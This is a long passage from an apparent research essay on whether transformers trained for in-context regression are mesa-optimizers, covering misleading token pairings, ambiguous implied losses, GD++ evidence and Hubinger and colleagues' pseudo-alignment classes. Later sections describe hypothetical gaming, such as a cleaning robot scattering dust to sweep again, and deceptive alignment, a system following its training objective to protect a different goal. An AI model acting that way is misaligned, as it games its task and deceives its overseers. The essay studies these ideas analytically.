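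It is less clear how the separator works. If the network still paired all neighbours, a separator e would replace the false pair (y_i, x_{i+1}) with (y_i, e) and (e, x_{i+1}). If e is zero, the pair (e, x_{i+1}) has the same error for every w, so it doesn't affect the estimate. The pair (y_i, e) adds ½(w·y_i)² to the loss, which penalises large weights. In the example with the query 2, adding the separator lowers the estimate from 2.5 to 0.5 and the prediction from 5 to 1, much closer to the correct answer of 2. But in the prompt 1, 2, 1, 2, it lowers w from 1 to 0.67, even further below the true weight.

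A zero separator therefore prevents wild estimates but also shrinks good ones. The tuned vector may do better, perhaps by disturbing the copying in the first layer, but the published error curves can't show whether it does.

The repair improved the result by changing only the prompt, but this doesn't clearly support the objection's first premise, that the prompt determines the in-context loss. The group found the separator by searching for a vector that works with this particular network, and a network with other weights would probably need a different one. The examples in the prompt were also the same with and without the separator.

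### Networks that get the right pairs

Alternating prompts are not difficult in themselves. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers on prompts of the form x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, …, x_query and compared them with least squares on the true pairs, the best possible estimator for that noise-free task. Akyürek and colleagues also trained their networks on alternating tokens, and those networks matched ridge regression. Training on such prompts rewards a network for pairing each input with its own target.

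The format used by Akyürek and colleagues makes this easier. An input token has a zero in the place reserved for targets, and a target token has zeros in the places reserved for inputs. If a layer wrongly paired y_i with x_{i+1}, the pair's input and target would both be zero, so it would not affect the fit. In the test by von Oswald and colleagues, inputs and targets are vectors of the same length in the same places, so a single token does not show whether it is an input or a target.

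In much of the theory, the network receives its pairs ready-made. Sander and colleagues object that this limits the reach of the results, because nothing guarantees that a transformer's first layer will form the pairs. Recent work on sequences whose elements depend on one another also uses ready-made pairs, so it does not address false ones. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied regression prompts in which neighbouring inputs resemble each other. They found that such a prompt is worth fewer independent examples than it contains. By their formula, 128 examples are worth about 60 independent ones if neighbouring inputs have a correlation of about 0.6 and the correlation fades with distance. The error is lower when the query resembles the preceding inputs, and this effect is much larger with softmax attention than with linear attention.

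But the linear-attention models in these experiments read tokens that already contain both x_i and y_i, and the softmax models have a separate channel for the targets. The training loss for every model included only the error at the query. The experiments therefore measure how much information correlated examples carry, but they don't show whether a network would pair each x_i with the correct y_i by itself.

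### A wrong loss or an unfamiliar prompt

One can describe the failure as the network competently minimizing the wrong loss. Training installed a loss over neighbouring tokens, but the user wants a low error on y_i given x_i, and the network lowers its own loss even though this worsens the user's error. In the training sequences, "fit each token to the one before it" and "fit each token to the one it depends on" select exactly the same pairs, so training could not favour either rule, just as training in the maze could not separate doors from red things. In alternating prompts, the two rules select different pairs. The least-squares control supports this description, because the network fails much as a good optimizer of the consecutive-pair loss would.

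On this view, premise 1 is false, because the numbers in a prompt don't determine which pairs count. Given the prompt 1, 2, 1, 2, a network trained on prompts that alternate inputs and outputs should estimate a weight of 2, while one that slides a window over the sequence estimates 1.

On the other description, there is nothing wrong with the loss. The base objective was next-token prediction on sequences in which every token depends on the one before, and the in-context loss applies the same criterion to the past of each sequence. If 1, 2, 1, 2 were a noisy sequence of that kind, all three steps would be equally good evidence about w, and 1 would be the correct least-squares estimate. The experimenters changed the task. Von Oswald and colleagues emphasize that both the data source and the loss in this test differ from those in training. For instance, the test ignores all predictions made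 after a target.

I find this persuasive about the training sequences, where it leaves no conflict between the two objectives.

The change of scoring rule is a less persuasive explanation for the alternating prompts, where it doesn't account for the whole failure. The best predictor for such a prompt multiplies by W after an input and guesses zero, the average input, after a target. A network that applies one linear map at every position can't do both, so it does worse than necessary even under the original next-token scoring rule, which counts the error at every position.

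A defender could correctly reply that training did not prepare the network for alternating prompts, since it never included any. The same was true of the agent that had never seen a blue door. If training mixed both kinds of sequence, a network could learn to recognize from the prompt which kind it had received. But as with the mixed priors, the prompt would select only from the rules that training had provided.

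The defence also saves premise 1 only if we amend it to require that the prompt come from the same kind of source as the training sequences, an amendment the stored prior already required. The sliding window is in the network's weights whether we attribute the error to the loss or to the prompt.

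## Whether a trained model has one identifiable objective

Anyone who attributes the false pairs to the network's loss, or to an unfamiliar prompt, has to know what the network minimizes. People who say its loss coincides with the training loss and people who say the two are distinct both assume that it minimizes a particular function, usually squared error. But a single computation can minimize several functions, and a one-layer network gets closer to the minimum of another function than to the minimum of squared error.

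### A second loss for the same layer

One gradient step of size η from zero on the squared error L(w) gives w = η Σ_i y_i x_i. Now take a different function,

J(w) = −Σ_i y_i (w·x_i) + ‖w‖²/(2η).

The first term falls as predictions grow in the direction of their targets, and the second stops the weights from growing without limit. J does not include the difference between a prediction and its target. Its gradient is −Σ_i y_i x_i + w/η, which is zero at w = η Σ_i y_i x_i. So on every prompt, the attention layer's single step towards the minimum of L also reaches the exact minimum of J.

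With the inputs (1, 2), the targets (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, L(w) is 2.5(2 − w)² and J(w) is 5w² − 10w.

| Weight | L(w) | J(w) |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1, where the layer stops | 2.5 | −5 |
| w = 2, the least-squares solution | 0 | 0 |

Judged by L, the layer should have gone further. Judged by J, going further would have been a mistake.

The choice matters most for stretched inputs. When both inputs double and the true weight stays at 2, the layer goes to w = 4, and L is as high as it was at the start. If the objective is L, the layer seems to optimize the right objective poorly. But J is now 5w² − 40w, which has its minimum at w = 4, so if the objective is J, the layer optimizes it perfectly, and that objective differs from the query error, as in the maze with blue doors. The layer's outputs and weights are the same under both descriptions.

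Several papers describe linear attention in terms that fit J better than squared error. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard result from online optimization that gradient steps from zero minimize a linear approximation of the loss plus ‖W‖²/(2η). It classifies linear attention as maximizing the similarity of predictions and targets, and reserves squared error for other architectures. *Exact Flow Linear Attention* (2025) derives linear attention from an "unbounded correlation objective". In *Attention as Conditioning* (2025), which compares attention with theories of animal learning, linear attention associates things because they occur together, and only the delta rule, which first subtracts what the memory already predicts, corrects errors. Even von Oswald and colleagues, who argued for squared error, describe linear attention in their second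 paper as a Hebbian rule, which strengthens associations between things that occur together.

With a single weight, J can also be written, up to a constant, as the squared error L plus a penalty of ½(1/η − Σ_i x_i²)w². The penalty is 2.5w² in the first example. With the doubled inputs it is −5w², which rewards large weights.

Other losses fit too, because a single step depends only on the gradient at the starting point. For example, if the targets are 1 and −1, a step of size 2η from zero weights on the logistic loss (the usual loss for yes-or-no questions) gives the same weights as a step of size η on squared error.

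### Preconditioned steps and rescaled losses

A preconditioned step adds another ambiguity, because it gives the same prediction as a plain step on the loss for rescaled inputs. Suppose the preconditioner makes the step four times as large along the first input direction. Doubling the first entry of every input, including the query, and taking a plain step has the same effect, because the learned weight for that entry doubles and multiplies a query entry that is also twice as large.

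Von Oswald and colleagues write that their preconditioning matrix "changes the loss", though they also present preconditioning as a better way of minimizing the original loss. Both descriptions are correct. Preconditioning rescales the weights, which doesn't affect the network's predictions if the examples determine the weights and the network finishes minimizing. It does affect them if the network stops early or has a penalty on the weights, since an equal penalty on the rescaled weights is an unequal one on the original weights.

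### The objective in use and the objective in appearance

A mesa-objective has to be the criterion a system actually uses, while a behavioral objective only has to fit the system's behavior. Hubinger and colleagues formally define the behavioral objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from actions) would recover. Arguably everything has one, even the bottle cap in their example. A function that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else fits its behavior perfectly, but we learn nothing about the cap from it.

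L and J both qualify as behavioral objectives of the attention layer. The definition of an optimizer in "Risks from Learned Optimization" also requires a system to represent its objective explicitly, and the layer shows little sign of doing so. It multiplies keys, queries and values, and no part of it computes the value of L or J.

This is close to nostalgebraist's charge that training has hard-coded the loss. A program for taking derivatives works on any function, whereas the transformer computes one particular function, which happens to be the derivative of squared error, and can't be retargeted to absolute error. Nostalgebraist argued that if this makes the transformer an optimizer, then every program is one, because any program's behavior maximizes some function, such as the score in the bottle cap example.

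It is fair to criticize calling a single layer an "optimizer". But this criticism doesn't refute the narrower claim, which nostalgebraist accepted, that the layer implements gradient descent on squared error. A commenter in the same discussion asked whether a circuit would count as retargetable if the prompt could switch it between three error measures, or if an experimenter could do so by changing one internal parameter. The commenter acknowledged that there may be no clear cutoff.

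Training selects networks by their outputs, so it can't determine which objective a network has. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent can press a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and it is rewarded when the lamp comes on. An agent whose objective is light and one whose objective is pressing the button behave identically, so training can't favour either, even though the timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp.

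An experimenter could tell those two agents apart by disconnecting the button. No such test exists for L and J in a one-layer network, because both give the same output on every possible prompt.

### What the comparisons with gradient descent show

Von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained layer matched the hand-set gradient step in its predictions, its weights and its sensitivity to the query. They compared the sensitivities partly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. This comparison gives much stronger evidence than a matching loss because it tests the implicit weight vectors themselves.

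None of this distinguishes L from J as the trained model's objective, because the hand-set layer it is compared with also minimizes J. Even if the trained and hand-set weights were identical, that would only show which computation the model performs.

Another experiment gives some reason to prefer L. The group applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Without scaling, both the layer and gradient descent diverged. When the group scaled each update by 0.75, the loss fell steadily over 50 applications, almost identically for both. In the small example, repeated steps without scaling take w from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and on toward 2, whereas a procedure that minimized a fixed J would stay at 1. Building a new J from the residuals before each step would also account for these steps, but L describes them all with the same formula.

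For deeper networks, which did better than plain gradient descent, von Oswald and colleagues needed a variant that they call GD++. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer replaces every input x_j by

x_j − γ Σ_i (x_i·x_j) x_i.

This shrinks the inputs most along directions where they are large. If the squared inputs sum to s along one of the main directions of the data, the sum becomes s(1 − γs)². With γ = 0.05, sums of 1 and 9 become about 0.9 and 2.7. The ratio falls from 9 to about 3, so one step size suits both directions better. In a network that applied the same layer twice, a single γ was enough to match the trained model. For five separate layers, the group tuned a step size and a γ for each, ten numbers in total, and again found almost perfect agreement. But with five layers they could no longer average the trained and constructed weights without raising the loss.

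### A critic's objections and the later evidence

A critic on an AI safety forum found the one-layer result convincing and the rest much less so. The sensitivities of the deeper models and the softmax models did not approach a cosine similarity of 1 with those of plain gradient descent, and the critic argued that a similarity of almost 1 between two linear models does not count as a match. GD++ did reach 1, but it added free parameters, and the critic suspected that the group had searched for an algorithm that fit. The critic also asked why one-layer networks didn't use GD++ if it was better.

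A layer updates inputs and targets at the same time, so the transformed inputs can help only the next layer. The worry about free parameters seems overstated, since adjusting ten numbers can't make two unrelated algorithms agree on thousands of random tasks. The suspicion that someone searched for an algorithm that matched is harder to dismiss, because an algorithm picked after plain gradient descent has failed needs to be tested on cases that weren't used to choose it.

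In the second paper, von Oswald and colleagues specified an algorithm that improves the preconditioning layer by layer. They tuned its settings to minimize prediction error, not to imitate the transformer. With k steps, its error almost perfectly matched that of networks with k linear attention layers. It also closely matched the error of standard softmax transformers with three and seven layers. However, matching error curves is weaker evidence than matching sensitivities.

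The group then trained linear probes to predict two quantities from the activations: the next state of the sequence, and the preconditioned input (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹s_t, where the columns of S are the earlier states. Both kinds of probe were more accurate in later layers and with longer contexts. This is unsurprising for the next state, because any good predictor's estimate should improve with depth and context. The result for the preconditioned input is more surprising, and the theory had predicted it. However, a probe can find a quantity that the network never uses.

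Von Oswald and colleagues also compressed a six-layer linear network. Its weight matrices consisted mostly of blocks proportional to the identity matrix, so they replaced each block with its average diagonal value. This left 16 parameters per head instead of 3,200. The compressed network had almost the same loss as the original, and so did a network with weights halfway between the two networks' weights. This rules out a great deal of hidden complexity. But they call the resulting expression "convoluted" and concede that it is hard to connect to their theory of mesa-optimization. Although their description of what the network computes was short and accurate, it didn't reveal an objective.

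### Mechanisms found since 2024

Other groups have tested GD++ further. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that linear transformers keep an implicit linear model and can discover even stronger algorithms, including when their weight matrices are diagonal. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025), Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues trained linear transformers on the broader task of filling in a missing block of a matrix. They restricted the networks in different ways, such as splitting the data between attention heads, and simplified the trained weights until an update rule emerged.

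The rule was the same every time, and when a single number is missing, it is GD++. Its two coefficients, measured relative to the size of the data, stayed near 1 and 1.9 from layer to layer. The extracted rule reproduced each layer's activations with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. These results largely answer the complaint about adjustable parameters.

The rule a transformer learns doesn't help identify an objective, because one can describe the network as reducing an error or as dividing. Lutz and colleagues stress that a transformer turns data into other data and has no direct access to the parameters that gradient descent would update. They compare the rule to the Newton–Schulz method for inverting a matrix. The comparison fits because solving least squares with one weight is a division. In the small example, the answer is 10/5, and the gradient steps 1, 1.5 and 1.75 are partial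 sums of the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to 2. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* also observes that gradient descent divides by repeated multiplication and addition.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained single softmax attention layers from random weights. In layers with two or more heads, the heads settled into a positive and a negative group, and the difference between the groups approximates a "debiased" gradient step. When attention scores are small, softmax gives each example a weight that is roughly a constant plus a multiple of (x_i − x̄)·x_q, where x̄ is the average input in the prompt. Subtracting one group's output from the other's cancels the constant and leaves a multiple of Σ_i y_i (x_i − x̄)·x_q.

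This is also the first step on a least-squares loss that includes a constant term, which is a slightly different objective from L. According to He and colleagues, a layer with a single head instead learns a kernel regressor, which averages the targets with weights that depend on similarity. Even that average minimizes a squared error, because it is the least-squares fit of a constant to the similarity-weighted targets.

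The critic was therefore right that softmax layers don't perform plain gradient descent. Researchers now accept that transformers can carry out a variety of procedures in context. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists several, including preconditioned and debiased gradient descent, Newton-type methods and ridge regression.

Work on discrete sequences shows that a model's prediction can minimize a loss even if its mechanism doesn't carry out that minimization. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that predict the next symbol by finding earlier occurrences of the most recent symbols and averaging what followed. A marker at the start of the sequence can act as extra observations of every symbol. Suppose the only symbols are A and B, and A has been followed by B three times and by A once. If the marker adds one observation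 of each symbol, the predicted probability of B after A is 4/6. This is also the value of p that exactly minimizes the loss −4 log p − 2 log(1 − p), but the circuit only looks up earlier occurrences and averages what followed them.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, give evidence that two different mechanisms can predict new sequences equally well. One is the lookup circuit. The other condenses the whole sequence into a summary of its source and uses that summary to adjust later layers. They identified the circuits in trained networks by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the prediction changed.

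### What "coincides" and "distinct" can still mean

If L and J fit a network equally well, its loss has the same form as the training loss when described by L but not when described by J, so that similarity can't support the objection. Someone who calls the objective distinct can't use J as evidence either, because J may only be a summary of behaviour, like the bottle cap's score.

Claims about predictions are safer. Whatever loss one attributes to the network, the gap between its output and m(P), the best prediction for the prompt, is the same, and training still supplied something the prompt did not. The narrow model from the example with two priors keeps its step size of 0.2 whether one calls it a step size, the strength of a penalty or a coefficient in J. But whether a high query error comes from a bad optimizer or a different objective does depend on the description.

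In deeper networks, interventions can narrow the choice. For example, adding the same constant to every target generally changes the prediction of a plain gradient step but not that of a debiased step. It is harder to distinguish gradient descent from a procedure that doesn't use the targets until the end. This procedure finds a number u by minimizing ½(Σ_i x_i²)u² − u x_q, which doesn't contain the targets, and then predicts u Σ_i x_i y_i. In the small example with the query 3, two rounds of either procedure with a step size of 0.1 give a prediction of 4.5. Suppose an experimenter adds the original targets, 2 and 4, to whatever the target entries hold after the first round. Gradient descent's prediction rises only to 7.5, because it has already taken a step based on the old targets. The other procedure's prediction doubles to 9, because it hasn't used the targets yet. The probes of von Oswald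 and colleagues suggest that trained networks combine the two approaches, and an experiment of this kind could measure how much of each they use.

Copies of a network trained from different random seeds may have different objectives. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a 2024 study of adversarial attacks, small changes to a prompt that cause large errors. Attacks on one regression transformer transferred poorly to others trained from different seeds, as did attacks between transformers and classical algorithms. Networks that agree on ordinary prompts can evidently compute different functions, so a loss identified in one trained network need not describe another.

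## Whether the differences are differences of goal or of belief

Someone who gives up the claim that the prompt fixes the in-context loss can still argue that the stored ingredients are assumptions about data. The penalty is an assumption about the usual size of the true weights, the error measure is one about the shape of the noise, and the sliding window is one about which tokens depend on which. A wrong assumption makes the network predict badly, just as wrong climate tables make a forecaster predict badly without changing what the forecaster is trying to do. On this view, the network and its training loss share the goal of good prediction, and any difference between them is a mistaken belief.

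Here, a computation has a "belief" if it relies on an assumption about its data that can be distinguished from the computation's goal, even if nothing mental is involved. The distinction is easy to draw for the maze agent but much harder for a regression network.

### Goodness of fit as an objective

The abstract of the first paper by von Oswald and colleagues states that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". In a 2022 forum thread about that paper, one commenter granted the technical point but denied that it mattered much, writing that "most functions are perfectly safe to optimize". The commenter argued that power-seeking and other worrying behaviours depend on which function a system optimizes, and arise when that function is consequentialist, meaning that it scores outputs by their effects on the world. A system that minimizes (x² − 2)², for example, only finds a square root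 of 2.

The reply appealed to the 2019 definition, which doesn't mention consequences. If only power-seeking systems counted as optimizers, then gradient descent, which trains the network, would not count either.

Another commenter agreed that these networks optimize "the goodness of fit of an internal representation to in-context data" and that they are not consequentialists. The commenter thought the result refuted one argument against mesa-optimizers, that training would never find a useful internal optimization algorithm, but not the argument that training favours optimizers with purely epistemic aims. In a later forum exchange, one participant proposed calling the harmless kind "mesa-induction". The other accepted the term but maintained that induction is a restricted type of optimization.

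Hubinger and colleagues give some support to each side. They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its designers or training selected it for, from its goal, which is what its own search optimizes for. This distinction doesn't require a goal to be about the world. But they are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. So a loss over ten pairs of numbers can be a mesa-objective without being a cause for alarm.

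That settles whether an epistemic objective can be a mesa-objective, but it leaves open whether this one differs from the base objective or the network is instead pursuing the base objective with false information.

### What more examples do

A natural test is to supply more evidence. Enough data should correct a mistaken belief, whereas a goal should survive any amount of it.

Suppose we apply ridge regression, with the narrow prior from the earlier example (a single weight, inputs of 1 or −1 and λ = 1), to tasks whose weights are usually much larger. With n examples, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate by n/(n + λ), which moves it a fraction λ/(n + λ) of the way to the prior's centre, zero. That fraction is a fifth with four examples and about a hundredth with 100.

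A predictor could instead have the correct wide prior but a different goal. Suppose it minimizes the expected squared error plus 0.24 times the square of its own prediction, so it trades some accuracy for smaller outputs. With four examples, it makes practically the same predictions as the narrow ridge regression on every prompt. With 100 examples, it still shrinks its predictions by almost a fifth, because more data doesn't change the penalty in its objective.

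The test would work if trained networks behaved like one of these two, but a single attention layer can't revise its assumptions as ridge regression does. The narrow layer has a fixed step of 0.2, which suits four examples. Given 16, it would sum over all of them and estimate 3.2 times the true weight.

Many theoretical models avoid this by dividing the sum by the length of the prompt. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* works out what training does to such a layer on noise-free tasks with standard normal weights. If the inputs have d independent entries of variance 1 and the training prompts have N examples, the trained layer multiplies its average by

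1/(1 + (d + 1)/N).

The factor compensates for the random variation in an average over N examples. With one dimension and N = 8, it is 0.8. A longer test prompt has less of this variation, but the factor stays the same because it is part of the trained weights. The table shows the average estimate as a fraction of the true weight.

| Examples in the prompt | Ridge regression, prior too narrow | Correct prior, dislike of large outputs | Averaging layer trained on 8 examples |
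|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The averaging layer's shrinkage comes from a setting that was best for eight examples and that the layer cannot change, not from a preference for small outputs. Yet this test makes the layer look like the predictor with the unusual goal.

The effect can be large. With 20 dimensions and training prompts of 40 examples, the shrinkage factor is 40/61, or about 0.66, so even an unlimited test prompt leaves a squared error of about 12 percent of the target's variance. With training prompts of 400 examples, that error falls to about 0.25 percent. The paper's general bound on the excess error has one term that falls as 1/M, where M is the length of the test prompt, and another that falls as 1/N² and doesn't depend on M. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the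 convergence proof to infinitely long training prompts, for which the shrinkage disappears. A deeper network needn't have this defect to the same degree. The error of the full transformer in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* fell from 0.02 with 20 examples to 0.0006 with 40.

More examples don't reveal a goal when the error measure is wrong, either. If the noise is symmetric, as with Laplace noise, least squares still converges to the right answer but needs more data. But suppose an instrument adds asymmetric noise, exponentially distributed with mean 1, to a constant c, and the task is to predict the next reading with the lowest squared error. The best prediction is the mean, c + 1. A network that minimizes absolute error will instead approach the median, about c + 0.69, and more readings won't close the gap.

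One can describe this network as having the goal of predicting the mean and a false belief that the noise is Laplace, for which the mean and median are equal. One can also describe it as having the goal of predicting the median and a correct belief about the noise. On long prompts, the two descriptions give the same predictions. A predictor's choice depends on both the probability and the loss it assigns to each possible error, so an observer who sees only the choice can often attribute a discrepancy to either.

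### The false pairs in a long prompt

The sliding window is the mistake with the most persistent effect. It adds the pairs (y_i, x_{i+1}) to the true pairs (x_i, y_i). Suppose the inputs are independent and standard normal, the targets are y_i = W x_i with W orthogonal, and the network fits every consecutive pair by unregularized least squares. Its estimate is the sum of the target-input products times the inverse of the sum of the input-input products. Over a long prompt with n examples, the sums behave as follows.

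- The products y_i x_iᵀ from the true pairs add up to about nW.
- The products x_{i+1} y_iᵀ from the false pairs have an average of zero, because the next input is independent of the last target.
- The input-input products add up to about nI from the true pairs and another nI from the false ones, since an orthogonal map preserves the size of its inputs.

The estimate therefore tends to nW·(2nI)⁻¹ = W/2. The network then predicts half the correct answer, so its squared error is a quarter of what it would be if it always predicted zero.

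With more data, the network's estimate settles more firmly on W/2, half the correct map W. Per example and per dimension, the loss over consecutive pairs averages 0.75 at W/2 and 1 at both W and the zero map. By the network's own criterion, the correct map is therefore no better than ignoring the input. Chance correlations between neighbours could explain the failure early in a prompt, but they fade as the prompt grows, and half of the error in the weights remains.

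Persistence is weaker evidence of a goal than it seems, because some beliefs also don't change with evidence. By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the data. The low-rank prior that Takanami and colleagues studied works this way, since no prompt can make the layer infer that a weight has a component outside the training subspace. Likewise, a network trained on ordinary sequences has no hypothesis under which every other step is random. If it assumes that one linear map governs every step, it will settle on the map that best fits all the steps, which is W/2. A sincere statistician with the same false model would also choose W/2.

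In ridge regression, the penalty's influence vanishes as data accumulates, because the penalty is added once while every example adds another squared error. This happens at the same rate whether the penalty represents a prior belief about the weights or a designer's preference for small ones, so the vanishing influence doesn't show that the penalty is a belief rather than a goal.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described another test, based on competence. An agent learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. If it gets lost, its capabilities have failed to generalize. If it finds its way to the arrow rather than the exit, its capabilities have generalized but its objective hasn't.

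The network with the false pairs passes this test as a case of a failed objective, because it finds the map with the lowest loss over consecutive pairs. But the ridge regression with the narrow prior, a very clear case of mistaken belief, also passes, because any predictor that reasons well from a false model is competently minimizing something.

The test works in the maze because the agent needs a representation of walls and corridors to reach anything at all, and an experimenter can study that representation separately from where the agent uses it to go. In the regression network, a single expression contains both the assumptions about the data and the criterion for choosing weights. To show convincingly that the difference is one of goal, an experimenter would have to find that the network represents the correct pairing somewhere and still fits the wrong pairs. Nobody has reported this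 for the regression networks, so a fixed false assumption is the simpler description.

This is a limited concession to the fallback objection. The false assumption determines which errors the network minimizes, so if a mesa-objective is the criterion a system uses in its own optimization, the assumption is part of the mesa-objective, even if it is epistemic.

### Proxies, approximations and useful mistakes

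Hubinger and colleagues sort pseudo-aligned systems into three classes. Their classification is preliminary, and the regression cases fit it unevenly.

A system is proxy aligned when it optimizes something that correlates with the base objective in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot that counts how often it has swept a dusty floor. This produces clean floors until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. The false pairs are also a case of proxy alignment, because fitting consecutive tokens well causes good predictions in the training sequences but not in alternating prompts.

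They also explain why training might favor a proxy. If the base optimizer works out in advance which variables matter, the trained system doesn't have to compute this itself. A child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without deducing that an injury would slightly lower its chances of reproducing 20 years later. The sliding window saves work in a similar way. Copying the previous token takes one attention layer and no knowledge of the data, whereas inferring from each prompt which tokens belong together would take more.

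A system is approximately aligned if its objective differs from the base objective only because of errors in representing it. The single linear layer comes closest to fitting this definition. Because it can't compute anything better, it keeps using least squares under Laplace noise, and it uses the average covariance of its training inputs where ridge regression would use the inputs in the prompt. The fit is imperfect because the layer approximates the prediction that minimizes L_train, not L_train itself.

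The most surprising fit is with suboptimality alignment, in which a system has the wrong objective but does well in training because it pursues that objective badly. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and which mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. The robot cleans diligently until it learns that this belief is false.

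Suppose that the narrow layer's objective, on its own training tasks, is the plain squared error over the context examples. In the prompt whose least-squares weight is 1, its single step stops at 0.80. Repeating the step would move the estimate to 0.96, then 0.992, and on towards 1, lowering the in-context loss each time. But the mean squared error in the weight, averaged over the training tasks, is 0.20 for one step and 0.25 for full least squares, because full least squares also fits the noise. With a single example per prompt, the errors would be 0.5 and 1. The layer predicts well because training has selected it for stopping short, and a layer that came closer to minimizing the in-context loss would predict less accurately.

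If the layer is instead described as minimizing a penalized loss, its solution is optimal. So the layer's class depends on which loss we attribute to it, and its behaviour can't determine which loss that should be.

The prior does not fit easily into any of the three classes. Hubinger and colleagues exclude robustly aligned systems that simply make mistakes. They note in a footnote that information about the base objective can enter a system through training without becoming part of its mesa-objective, and their example, a prior on tasks, is close to the case of the regression network. By their account, then, λ is a belief, even though it appears in the same ridge regression formula as the squared error. This is the strongest textual support for the fallback objection, but it applies better to the penalty than to the pairing rule, which determines what counts as an error.

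### Objectives that point to the input

The same footnote is part of a discussion of how a system might come to follow the base objective after long training. In internal alignment, training encodes the objective in the weights. In corrigible alignment, the system learns about the objective from its input, and training gives it a goal that "points to" that information. The stored goal is then something like "do whatever this part of the input indicates", which can be shorter than a full description of what to do.

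A regression network resembles this. It stores an instruction to fit whatever targets are in the prompt, rather than any particular w_true. That may be what people mean when they say the prompt supplies the loss.

The resemblance is limited because a corrigibly aligned system points to a model of the base objective, whereas the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4) contains only evidence about one task, and the weights contain the rule for using it. Such a rule can also pick out the wrong part of the input, which makes the resulting objective worse. In alternating prompts, the sliding window picks out x_{i+1} as a target half of the time.

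Hubinger and colleagues worry that a system with a model of the base objective might become deceptive, following that objective during training to protect a different one. For this to happen, they say, the system must have an objective that extends across updates to its weights, have a model of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. The regression network meets none of these conditions. Its in-context loss exists only for a single prompt and does not refer to the network's future. *Deep Learning for Physicists* similarly describes deception as a risk for a model that has its own objective and understands that it is being trained.

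### Reward as an observation

The dispute over regression repeats an older one about reinforcement learning, where the case for a goal looks stronger at first. In meta-reinforcement learning, engineers train a network on many related tasks and give it its own past actions and rewards as inputs. A standard task is the bandit problem, a choice between slot machines with unknown odds. Researchers at DeepMind froze the weights of such a network after training and found that it still improved at each new problem as it played. One of them, Matt Botvinick, described a second learning algorithm emerging "out of thin air". Hubinger and colleagues had said this kind of research came closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

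When a summary of the work appeared on an AI safety forum in 2020, many readers took it as strong evidence for mesa-optimization. A critic answered that the result was basic theory, since a policy that can't observe everything it needs to know has to depend on what it has seen so far. In the critic's view, a bandit player that looks at past rewards is no more remarkable than a Pong player that looks at the ball.

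For example, suppose one machine pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A player tries machine A and wins. By Bayes' rule, A is now the good machine with a probability of 0.8, so the chance of winning on A again is 0.8·0.8 + 0.2·0.2 = 0.68, against 0.32 on B. The player should therefore stay with A after a win and switch to B after a loss. The policy treats the reward like any other clue about which machine is good, even though an observer would say that reward reinforces the player's choices. It only needs to remember a running count of wins and losses.

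Others replied that trained networks do more than pick the machine that won last. They cited research reporting that the networks' internal states track the statistics an ideal Bayesian player would need. This makes the behaviour more impressive but not more goal-like, since it describes how the network forms beliefs about the machines. The critic was also content to call the result a separate learning algorithm, but denied that it was much evidence about whether networks contain search.

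Reward in these inputs plays the same role as the targets y_i in regression. During training, the reward shown to the network always equals the reward used to train it. After training, only the reward shown can affect what the network does. If an experimenter displayed wins for a machine that paid nothing, the network would presumably keep choosing that machine. One could say either that the display had misled the network or that the displayed reward had been its goal all along. As with the red doors, training gives no reason to prefer either account.

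One suggestion from the 2020 discussion would create a clearer difference of goal. If the outer algorithm rarely receives a reward, it learns slowly, and an inner learner might do better with its own reward signal that gives faster feedback. For example, in a long maze with a reward only at the exit, the inner signal might reward reaching unexplored corridors. This signal would come from the network's weights instead of its input, and an agent that followed it could pass a visible exit to keep exploring, even if it had better information about the maze. The person who made the suggestion thought a simpler explanation was more likely, that the inner learner merely adapts faster than the outer one. After the criticism, they revised the post to say that there was little evidence for mesa-optimization in existing systems.

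A related method, algorithm distillation, trains a transformer to predict the actions in the recorded learning histories of reinforcement learners. The training loss measures prediction error, yet the trained network earns more and more reward on a new task with its weights frozen, and it learns from less data than the algorithm it imitates. The outer loss concerns prediction while the apparent inner aim is reward, a difference in kind that never arises in regression. A defender of the belief reading can still say that the network is predicting what an improving learner would do next, since the recorded histories show learners improving.

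### Language models

In 2024, there wasn't enough evidence to apply any of these distinctions to language models. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found the evidence that transformers can solve simple supervised problems by mesa-optimization "overwhelming", but said a key unknown was which mesa-objectives transformers can support beyond these problems. It was also unclear whether training on text leads to mesa-optimization at all, and researchers still disagreed about which algorithm a transformer runs on linear regression. Anwar and colleagues asked for more rigorous ways to distinguish mesa-optimization from the rival theory that in-context learning consists of pattern-matching rules tied closely to the training data.

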